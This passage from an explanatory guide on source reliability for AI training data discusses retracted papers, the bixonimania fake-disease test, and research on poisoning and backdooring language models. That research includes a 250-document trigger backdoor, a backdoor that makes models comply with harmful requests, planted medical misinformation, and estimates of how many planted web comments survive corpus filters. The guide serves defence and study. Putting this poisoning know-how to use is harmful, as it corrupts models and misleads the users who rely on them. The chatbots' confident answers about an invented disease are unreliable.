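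Web search does not make AI tools reliable on retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers in mid-2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, its retraction status and the reason for any retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which are designed for research, did not get all five right for any paper.

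That standard is strict, because a single wrong answer out of five counts as failure and the raters marked "controversial" as wrong. For someone exploring a topic, a better measure is how often a tool cited the retracted paper in its overview without a warning. Microsoft Copilot did this for 2 of the 15 papers and SciSpace for 8.

A model that cites few retracted papers may still be unreliable. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) wrote 93 questions of the form "Which study concludes that …?", each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. The right answer was to name that paper and warn that it had been retracted. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in 46 or 47 (the article gives both numbers). DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, so it would rank first by that measure, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

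One company's experience suggests that correction registers help. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of them without noting any of the retractions. The company then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources, and its tool cited five in a repeat test in August. A register lookup should produce a drop like this, though Consensus may have made other changes in those two months.

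A notice in the document can also help. Thelwall's set of ordinary papers accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title, and when he gave his three models the full texts, their outputs reported the retraction in eight of nine cases. However, a PDF saved before the retraction has no such notice. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes uploaded PDFs as a blind spot. Removing a retracted paper from a search tool's index does not help a user who uploads an old copy. The user can avoid the problem by looking up the DOI before uploading.

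## Recognising deliberately planted publications

A correction register lists only mistakes that somebody has reported, and people who publish a falsehood on purpose have no reason to report it. Planted content differs from an error in its author's intent, which a checker can't see on the page. In the phishing example, the explainer's figure of 42 messages may be a typing mistake, but the rival vendor who exaggerates the filter's failures knows that the figure is false.

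An error usually shows up when the checker traces the claim to its source, because the paper behind the explainer has a different figure. But a planted claim can pass every step, since whoever planted it may also have written the "primary source". The checker would then mark the claim "supported" and have to rely on the record's second entry, which covers whether the source had good grounds for it. For that entry, the checker first has to ask whether the authors exist and whether anyone did the study.

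Jokes can cause the same problem even when the author doesn't mean to deceive anyone for long. On April Fools' Day 2006, the medical journal *BMJ* described "motivational deficiency disorder", an invented disease whose main symptom was extreme laziness. A crawler that copied the text without its date would collect a false medical claim. A dataset builder can remove such a page without determining the author's motive. The motive matters more when deciding whether to trust the author's other work.

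### Signs to check

| Sign | How to check | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Authors or institutions that seem not to exist | Look for the authors' other work and staff pages, and for the institution's own website | Junior researchers and people outside universities may have little online presence |
| No independent confirmation | Trace other pages that make the claim and see whether any of them rests on separate observations | The finding may be new |
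| Near-identical copies on new domains | Search for an unusual sentence, then look up when the owners registered the domains | News agencies and press offices send the same text to many sites |
| A subject with no earlier literature | Search for the term in documents published before this one | Somebody has to publish first |

Every sign of a planted publication has an innocent explanation, so several signs together are much stronger evidence than one alone. It is ordinary for an unknown author to write about a familiar disease, but a paper warrants closer checking if the author, the university and the disease are all unknown.

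In August 2025, the journal *Medicine* retracted a case report about a man with no symptoms whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics had noticed that its images seemed to come from a 2015 April Fools' article on "Tin Man syndrome". According to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report*, the journal also retracted five other papers with shared authors. An email about the case, posted by Retraction Watch, shows that the grounds included a general lack of public records confirming the authors' affiliations, some out-of-date affiliations, and incomplete details from the corresponding author.

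Some honest authors would fail those checks too. According to the retraction notice, the authors also could not supply the necessary documentation, which is stronger evidence. A journal can demand patient records or raw data, but someone assembling a corpus usually has to judge from what is public.

Copies on new domains are the easiest sign for software to find. They help identify automated networks such as Pravda, but not a single fake on a respectable website.

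### The invention of bixonimania

In April 2026, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Nature* that researchers had invented a disease to see whether chatbots would accept it as real. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, led the team. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly gave people sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts the report's main findings.

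The name first appeared in March 2024 in a post on Medium, where anyone can publish. The team published two such posts and then two preprints, papers shared before peer review. Preprints.org received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and posted it the next day. According to the abstract, the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (2024), which describes a clinical trial of blue light, followed on 6 May, two days after submission.

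The New Daily's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* (2026) notes that the team also invented the authors' names, affiliations and funding. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine. At least one of the preprints stated, "This entire paper is made up."

The second preprint fails several of the checks above:

- **Authors and institutions.** The funders include the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" and the "University of Fellowship of the Ring". The section on contributions credits an N. Skanesson, who is missing from the list of authors.
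- **Earlier literature.** Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those carry the date 2023, before the team had published the word.
- **The study itself.** The methods section says that the researchers recruited "fifty made-up individuals". The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but a table gives fifty in each.

A specialist could have recognised the paper as planted from its text alone. It reports results for skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red.

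However, the clearest admissions are in the body of the paper. Apart from the skin types and wavelengths, the abstract reads like that of an ordinary trial, with p-values and a call for further research. A person or search tool that used only the abstract would miss the words "made-up". The copies test would not have helped either, because the team published only four texts, on established websites.

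### What chatbots and researchers repeated

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

The answers to questions that described symptoms without naming the condition are the stronger evidence. A chatbot asked about "bixonimania" by name might describe it without having any source for the term, but one that produces the name unprompted must have taken it from somewhere. These quoted answers prove that the mistake happened, but not how often. All three products have changed since, and several chatbots began to give correct answers after the report in *Nature*.

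People repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. Their article, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* on 27 November 2024. In the discussion, they call bixonimania an "emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and cite one of the preprints.

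The claim about the invented disease fit the authors' own results, in which patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. That may explain why the authors did not find the claim odd, but it doesn't excuse citing a paper with made-up participants.

*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. In the sixteen months before that, anyone who checked whether a peer-reviewed paper mentioned bixonimania would have found one. The article did not independently confirm the disease, because its statement about it came from the preprint and not from the 250 patients. Yet each step from blog post to preprint to medical journal had made the claim look more respectable. The same thing happens when authors copy a fabricated reference from one another, except that here the cited document existed.

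The server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after the *Nature* report. Its notice on *Bixonimania* gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content".

### Training or search

Osmanovic Thunström wanted a case that would leave "breadcrumbs throughout the whole system" and so show how training data become answers. The published answers can't show that, because a chatbot would produce the same sentence whether it learned the name in training or found it through a web search.

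The earliest answers more likely came from search than from training, because at the end of April 2024 the word was about six weeks old and developers normally need months to train and release a model. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so any answer from earlier in the month must have been based on the blog posts alone. Osmanovic Thunström has said that she didn't expect preprints to carry so much weight, but the first answers may not have drawn on them at all.

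In 2025, ChatGPT might still suggest the disease to someone who described the symptoms, but it was again unclear where such an answer came from, because newer models could have trained on the posts, the preprints and the *Cureus* article or found them by searching the web. Distinctive details help only partly. An answer that gave the rate of 1 in 90,000 would point to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, but wouldn't show whether the model had learned the figure in training or found it through search. The tests suggested for the Pravda network, such as switching off web search, would have been more useful.

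Withdrawing a preprint can stop a search tool from finding it, but does not remove the claim from a model that has already learned it.

### The objection to leaving fakes online

The second preprint stayed online without a warning for 23 months. During that time, people who asked about sore eyes could receive a false diagnosis without having agreed to take part in an experiment. The disease was mild, so the harm was probably small, but a person with a real eye infection might have turned off the computer and waited. Crawlers may also have copied the preprints into datasets that the team can't correct.

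In the team's defence, the warnings were hard to miss for anyone who read the papers. The test also produced evidence about commercial chatbots and careless citation that a closed laboratory test could not have. If the team had removed everything in May 2024, nobody would have learned that medical researchers would cite the papers.

That defence justifies a short test better than a long one. Chatbots had already repeated the claim in April, before the second preprint appeared. A public explanation that summer would have preserved the main result and might have prevented the citation in *Cureus*. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* avoided the problem by inserting false comments only into stored copies of web pages and private test sites, because live tests could harm users or systems. This method could measure what reaches a training corpus, but not what a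 commercial chatbot would tell a patient.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Four texts were enough to get bixonimania into chatbots' answers, though the early answers probably came from search rather than the models' parameters. Until recently, researchers assumed that planting something in a model's parameters required a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, a larger corpus would have offered some protection, since even 0.1% of a very large corpus is more text than most attackers could place.

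Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) using a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text.

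With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this made little difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training text was

250 × 1,680 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

For a model with 600 million parameters and the usual amount of text for its size, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

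The number of documents also mattered more than the percentage in other tests. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, added in finetuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. In that case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the result.

Souly and colleagues studied only a few behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments therefore don't support the claim, which might appear in an explainer, that 250 documents are enough to make any chatbot believe a lie.

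There is also reason to expect false beliefs to behave differently from backdoors. A backdoor's secret trigger appears only in the planted documents, so no other document teaches the model a competing response. But thousands of pages contradict the claim that a common vaccine is dangerous, so the number of planted documents needed to teach it should grow with the number of accurate ones. A made-up disease such as bixonimania is closer to a backdoor, because no page denied its existence before the experiment. If this reasoning is right, the danger is greatest in data voids, meaning topics on which little has been written.

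### False medical claims in a training set

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing false beliefs in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models, by adding medical misinformation to it. According to a summary for physicians by the hospital system NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

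The researchers found the "harm" in that sentence by testing models, not patients. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes the result more carefully, as harmful models that "could compromise patient safety". The poisoned share of the training data is also about six times the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned. The two teams planted different things and measured different outcomes, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder it is to plant a belief than a backdoor.

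The study's supplement lists how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and the names of medicines are among the rarest. If accurate text dilutes false text, a lie about a rarely mentioned medicine should need fewer copies to influence a model than one about blood pressure.

Most of the medical terms come from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts. These archives are far better sources than the open web, but PubMed Central also contained the *Cureus* article on dark circles. A builder who kept only text from medical archives would have excluded the Medium posts but could still have included their claim through that article.

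As a defence, Alber and colleagues propose checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical relationships in a fixed form, such as "this medicine treats that disease". For example, if a model writes that an antibiotic cures asthma, the check identifies the medicine, the disease and the claimed relationship, finds no such link in the graph and flags the sentence.

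The screen examines answers, so it works the same way whether a falsehood came from training, a search or the model's own invention. However, it can confirm only what somebody has entered in the graph. A strict screen would catch bixonimania, which would have no entry, but it would also flag a genuine treatment that was newer than the graph. Anyone choosing such a tool should therefore ask for its precision as well as the share of false claims it catches, as with software that looks for fabricated references.

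### How much planted text survives filtering

Experiments that add poisoned text directly to a dataset skip a difficulty for the attacker, which is getting the text there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the odds for false comments on other people's web pages. Its method, HalfLife, multiplies the chance of passing each stage between a web page and the finished corpus:

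P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page not filtered out)

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. When they replaced real comments with planted ones, the software that turns web pages into plain text captured 71.9% of them. The Olmo 3 project's filters then let through 5.5% of those. The product of these three rates is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

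The 5.5% combines three filters. The table applies each stage to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The extracted text includes the comment | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| Rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| Language filter, which keeps English | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
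| Quality classifier | 47.1% | about 1,300 |

The filters evaluate the whole page, so a well-written article helps a planted comment beneath it pass. Pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. The signs listed earlier would not help identify these pages, because they have a real author, a familiar domain and an established subject.

The 0.13% is an estimate of the chance that a comment would reach the corpus if someone tried to plant it on a randomly chosen page, not the share of training data already poisoned. The true figure may be lower because some websites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show. It may also differ for other developers, whose crawlers and filters are often secret.

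The paper compares the 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's data. This overstates the threat in one respect, because a planted comment averages about 37 words and a Wikipedia article is usually much longer. The two percentages are also calculated from different totals, since the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering.

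A second comparison uses the 250 documents from Souly and colleagues. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, planting 250 comments in a corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. But the 250 documents were more than 30 times as long as a typical comment, and they taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The calculation shows that planted text can reach a corpus in quantity, but not that 250 comments would change what a model says about a medicine.

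Rewriting removes some planted text, but often not the most worrying kind, which is false or slanted claims. When the researchers put their samples through the kind of rewriting used to produce derived corpora, it removed the poison signal from nonsense strings and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the false or slanted claims survived. A fluent claim looks like content worth keeping, so a rewriting model that follows its instructions will preserve it.

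### What remains after instruction tuning

To see whether surviving comments would affect a model, the researchers planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, then finetuned each one to follow requests, using data that contained no planted text. For each test question, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

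| Model | Stage | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | Before tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters | After tuning | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Before tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | After tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

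At the highest dose, the planted text raised the small model's score by 18.6 percentage points before tuning and 7.4 after, so about 40% of the effect remained. In the large model, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, so about 14% remained. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, an effect of two or three points may be mostly noise.

The results at the lowest dose, 0.001% of the corpus, provide some support for counting planted documents instead of measuring their percentage. Before tuning, this dose moved the small model by 3.0 points and the large one by 11.2. The large model's corpus was 20 times as big, so the same percentage amounted to about 520,000 tokens of planted text, compared with 26,000 for the small model.

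Those 520,000 tokens shifted a preference from 52.5% to 63.7%, and tuning removed most of the shift. Souly and colleagues used slightly fewer tokens, 420,000, to plant a reliable backdoor in a much larger model. The experiments differ in many ways, but the results fit the argument that a belief with competing evidence is harder to plant than a response to a secret phrase.

The results are only partly reassuring. Models with 1.3 billion parameters are tiny by current standards, a preference between two famous companies is not a factual claim, and the test compared probabilities without examining what a model would write in a conversation. Some of the planted text imitated a chat transcript, which a filter could easily detect. A plainer version without speaker labels worked almost as well before tuning but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards.

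### Defences

Website owners can require accounts for commenting, limit how fast anyone can post, and use moderation tools that flag repeated comments. WordPress accounts for about 85% of pages with comments, so better default settings there would protect a large part of the web.

Dataset builders can remove comments before converting a page to text, or filter them separately from the article. Removal is simpler but discards useful discussions, including comments that point out errors in the article. Builders can also give less weight to pages that let people post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier.

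None of this would have stopped bixonimania, because the false claim was in the main text of documents on established sites. For a small finetuning set or reference collection, a person can check who wrote any document that introduces an unfamiliar disease, product or event, and search for earlier literature on the subject. Nobody can do that for billions of pages, but software could list terms that first appear after a certain date and occur in only a handful of related documents. Most of the listed terms would be genuinely new, so being on the list would be a reason to look for independent confirmation, not to delete the documents.

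Planted pages are a bigger concern for builders who work in languages with less text online, because the same number of pages makes up a larger share of the corpus and fewer accurate pages are likely to contradict them.

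## Preparing documents for training and for derived corpora

Builders have to decide what to do with each document, even when they have far too many to check. They can exclude it, change its weight in the corpus, have a model rewrite it, extract facts from it, or label it. Most pipelines combine several of these.

| Choice | What it removes | What it lets through | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
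| Exclude | Whole sites, topics or documents | The same claims on sites that nobody has listed | Accurate text that matches the rule, including refutations |
| Weight | Little, though low-scoring pages count for less | Fluent pages with wrong facts, sometimes several times over | Influence of sound pages in plain or awkward prose |
| Rewrite | Clutter and poor style | Fluent false claims | Dates, sample sizes and other conditions |
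| Extract | Everything outside the chosen fields | Misread facts in a tidy form | Doubts, denials and definitions |
| Label | Nothing | The whole text, including any falsehood | Upkeep, for an uncertain effect in training |

### Excluding sites and topics

The filter that takes the least compute uses only a page's address. *TildeOpen LLM* describes one in a current pipeline. The developers examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and found unsafe content and poor machine translations among them. They then discarded pages from blacklisted domains, from sources with more than four subdomains (usually spam) and from domains with pornographic keywords in their names. Some blacklists include propaganda domains banned in the EU, where bodies such as Latvia's media council restrict access to them.

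A blacklist is easy to apply and explain, and a single entry can remove thousands of pages. But it removes a site's weather forecasts along with its propaganda, and it leaves in the corpus any copies of a banned broadcaster's articles that unlisted sites have reposted. The Pravda network consists of such reposting sites, on so many domains that a list could easily miss some.

The TildeOpen developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text after applying their domain blacklists, so blocking domains was not enough to remove it. They do not report where the propaganda came from, and it may have been copied from banned sites or written by other people.

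The developers therefore also filtered the Russian text by subject. They used software to sort the documents into 200 clusters according to which words tend to occur together, then dropped every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Word clusters group texts by subject, not accuracy. An article claiming that Ukraine runs secret weapons laboratories and one refuting it share most of their vocabulary, so they would probably fall in the same cluster. The filter would remove both, along with honest Russian-language work on history. The paper does not estimate how much accurate text the filter removed. The developers also applied this step only to Russian, so a translation of the same claim into German or Latvian would have been checked only against the blacklists.

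The pipeline's other rules deal with the surface of the text. For example, they discard documents with fewer than 50 words and documents in which digits make up more than 11% of the characters. These rules remove a lot of junk, but they could also have side effects that the paper does not discuss:

- A one-sentence correction notice is under 50 words, so the pipeline would drop it and keep the long article that it corrects.
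- A threat report's appendix of network addresses would probably exceed the limit on digits, while a press summary of the report would pass.
- To protect privacy, the pipeline replaces email addresses with invented ones. A threat report that lists the addresses attackers used would come out with false ones.
- The pipeline strips repeated lines from the beginnings and ends of documents. A standard footer such as "This site publishes satire" could disappear with the advertisements.

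A builder can check for such effects by running a few dozen documents with known warnings and corrections through the pipeline and reading the output.

### What a quality score measures

Weighting determines how often a document is used in training. The TildeOpen developers weighted by language, repeating text in the smaller languages up to about 2.4 times so that the model would perform more evenly across all 34. Repetition increased their Latvian text from 9.8 billion tokens to 22.9 billion, while the Russian text was not repeated. Repetition also means that the model trains on an error on a Latvian page more than twice as often, in a language with fewer other pages to contradict it.

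The Olmo 3 developers weighted pages by quality instead. Their classifier gives higher scores to pages whose words and phrases more closely resemble its examples of good text, which favours clear explainers. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores educational value in a similar way.

Neither score measures truth, because the software never compares the page with its source. If one version of the phishing explainer correctly gave the number of messages that got past the filter as 24 out of 200, and another gave it as 42, the two should receive almost the same score because they differ only by two swapped digits. If that score is high, Olmo 3's weighting would repeat the false version as often as the true one.

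A quality filter that favours good writing may also improve accuracy on average, since publishers that pay for editing often pay for fact-checking too. But it would give extra weight to the errors of respectable publishers, which few readers would question. It could also favour a secondary publication over its primary source, because a friendly explanation may score higher than a regulator's table or a terse technical notice.

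The builder of a small corpus can weight publishers by accuracy, for example by tracing ten quotations from each one to their sources and reducing the weight of those with several major errors. This takes hours of human work per publisher, so it suits a finetuning set or a reference collection better than billions of web pages.

### Rewriting and lost conditions

Rewriting makes awkward prose clear but leaves most fluent false claims in place, as the experiments with planted comments showed. When a document is accurate, the greater danger is that the rewriting model drops the conditions that made the document's claims true.

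The best evidence on this comes from summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding broader:

- It describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
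- It changes the past tense of a result into the present tense.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One abstract reported that either of two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the duration, and added a general claim of safety.

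Six of the ten models produced broad conclusions significantly more often than the original texts did. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude did not. The table shows how often four models drew a broad conclusion when summarising 100 medical abstracts under three different prompts. The abstracts themselves had such a conclusion 20% of the time.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
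|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have led the models to produce them, but they did not test this explanation.

For 100 of the medical articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', so the models are not simply copying a human habit. However, the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might draw broad conclusions more often.

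Peters and Chin-Yee overstate one result when they write that LLaMA 3.3 70B was 39 times more likely than the abstracts to draw a broad conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio, where odds are the share with an outcome divided by the share without it. The shares with a broad conclusion were at most 93% for the model and 20% for the abstracts, so the model drew broad conclusions less than five times as often. An explainer that quoted "39 times more likely" would repeat the paper's error.

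The measure also counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim, which sometimes distorts the finding but is often harmless. In every column of the detailed results for the older models, the number of broadened summaries equals the number with a change of tense. This is either a mistake in the table or a sign that tense largely determined the classification. Examples like the one about dulaglutide are therefore stronger evidence of harm than the percentages.

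All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, and the study tested summaries, not the longer rewrites that builders use for pretraining. Builders should therefore measure the rate for their own model and prompt. One useful setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend having the software instruct the model to report results in the past tense.

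Checking the output is safer than relying on a prompt. For the phishing explainer, a builder could list the items that every rewrite must contain: 24 of 200 messages, one commercial filter, and March 2025. A program can reject any rewrite that omits one. It can't reliably detect that "may" has become "does", so a person should still read a sample.

### Extracting facts from a threat report

Extraction goes further than rewriting and keeps only the facts that fit a fixed set of fields, such as the attacker's name and the method of attack. The resulting records are easy to search and to turn into training questions.

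In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real threat reports averaging 3,009 words, whereas earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The models had to extract the hacking group, the start date of its campaign, the software vulnerabilities it exploited and its method of attack. The table gives the range of results across the three models when the prompt included no worked examples. Recall is the share of the correct facts that a model found.

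| Field | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Method of attack | 53–68% | 74–83% |

The models found most of the vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of those they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues explain that a threat report often mentions other groups, earlier campaigns and techniques used elsewhere. A model can extract such a detail correctly but attach it to the wrong attack, which would put a false statement in the derived corpus.

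Repeating the extraction exposes few of these errors. When the researchers ran each task ten times, the scores varied by at most about two percentage points, so most of the mistakes probably recurred. GPT-4o's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy. For vulnerabilities, the two differed by 28 percentage points on average, so it is risky to keep only the records that a model rates highly.

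Worked examples and finetuning had mixed effects in tests by Mezzi and colleagues, although they conclude in their discussion that neither improves performance. Examples in the prompt raised precision on vulnerabilities for all three models. Finetuning raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 68% to 89% but lowered its score on campaigns from 77% to 61%. The finetuned versions of GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores in every field, so one set may be a copying error. A builder should test each field separately, preferably with a newer model.

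The study counted wrong and missing facts but not lost warnings. An invented paragraph shows how a warning can disappear:

> In March 2025, a group we call Copper Finch sent phishing emails to staff at 40 hospitals. An anonymous forum post says the group stole patient records from all of them. We found no evidence for that claim, but logs confirm theft at two hospitals. The group may have used an AI model to write the emails. In this report, an "affected" hospital is one where at least one person received an email.

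Suppose the builder's software goes through the paragraph sentence by sentence and fills in three fields: who, did what, to whom or with what.

| Statement in the report | Extracted record | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| A forum post says that the group stole records from all 40 | Copper Finch / stole patient records / 40 hospitals | The anonymous source, and the analysts' rejection of the claim in the next sentence |
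| The group may have used an AI model | Copper Finch / used / AI model | "May" |
| Staff at 40 hospitals received emails, which the report counts as "affected" | Copper Finch / affected / 40 hospitals | The definition of "affected" |

The sentence "We found no evidence for that claim" produces no record, because it describes no action by the group. A second program then turns the records into questions and answers. One question is how many hospitals Copper Finch stole patient records from. The answer is given as 40, although the report was accurate and stated explicitly that no evidence had been found for that number.

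The builder can prevent this by adding fields that record who makes the claim, whether the report confirms, doubts or rejects it, and the exact passage with the sentences before and after it. The training question should then be "How many thefts did the analysts confirm?", with the answer "two". If the builder keeps the forum claim, the same sentence should include the fact that the report rejects it.

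A person should compare a random sample of records with the original reports. If none of 100 sampled records has lost a warning, the true rate of loss could still be about 3%, or 30,000 faulty records in a million.

### Passages without their definitions

"Affected" in the example is an ordinary word with a special meaning, and real reports contain many such words. The MIT working paper on ransomware counted an attack as AI-driven if a listed group had carried it out. NewsGuard's audit counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer also urged caution. When a pipeline splits a report into passages, it may separate a number from the definition behind it.

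*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about terms that a document defines for itself, with and without the definition. In one real contract, "Trademarks" means only the names in an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must also report misuse of a similar name not on the list, and it answered correctly only when given the definition.

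The researchers also invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without definitions, the models did worst on familiar words with new meanings.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong answers | GPT-6-astra, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Familiar word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

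Unlike an invented word, a redefined word gives no sign that it needs explaining. The models also often repeated their errors. When DeepSeek got a question wrong, 41% of the time it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts.

Adding the source's definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 70% to 97%. A short explanation that a model drafted from the source worked almost as well, at 95%. An explanation that DeepSeek wrote from its own knowledge barely helped, at 71%. A builder who adds definitions to passages should therefore take them from the document rather than ask a model what the term usually means.

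Definitions helped less in real contracts, where they corrected 163 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and some questions were faulty. Models had drafted the answer keys, and when one of the researchers reviewed 27 questions, most chosen because checking models had disagreed, 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source. Wu and Xiao tested models reading passages, so the study does not show how much a missing definition matters in training. But a model that writes training questions also reads passages and could make the same mistakes.

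### What 40,000 false documents teach a model

Labelling seems to avoid these losses because it keeps the whole document and adds a warning, but the most direct evidence suggests that the warning may not work in training.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deliberately trained models on falsehoods. They chose 24 false claims in four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
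- earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

For each claim, they prepared a training set in three steps:

1. They wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true, with background and supporting arguments.
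2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and then wrote and revised 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens.
3. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result, normally with one false claim per model.

They then measured "belief depth", meaning how closely the planted claim behaved like something the model had learned in the usual way. They used three kinds of test, illustrated here with the false claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

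To test generality, the researchers checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

To test robustness, the researchers warned the model that its finetuning had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that made the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

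They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones, then checked how it classified the planted claim.

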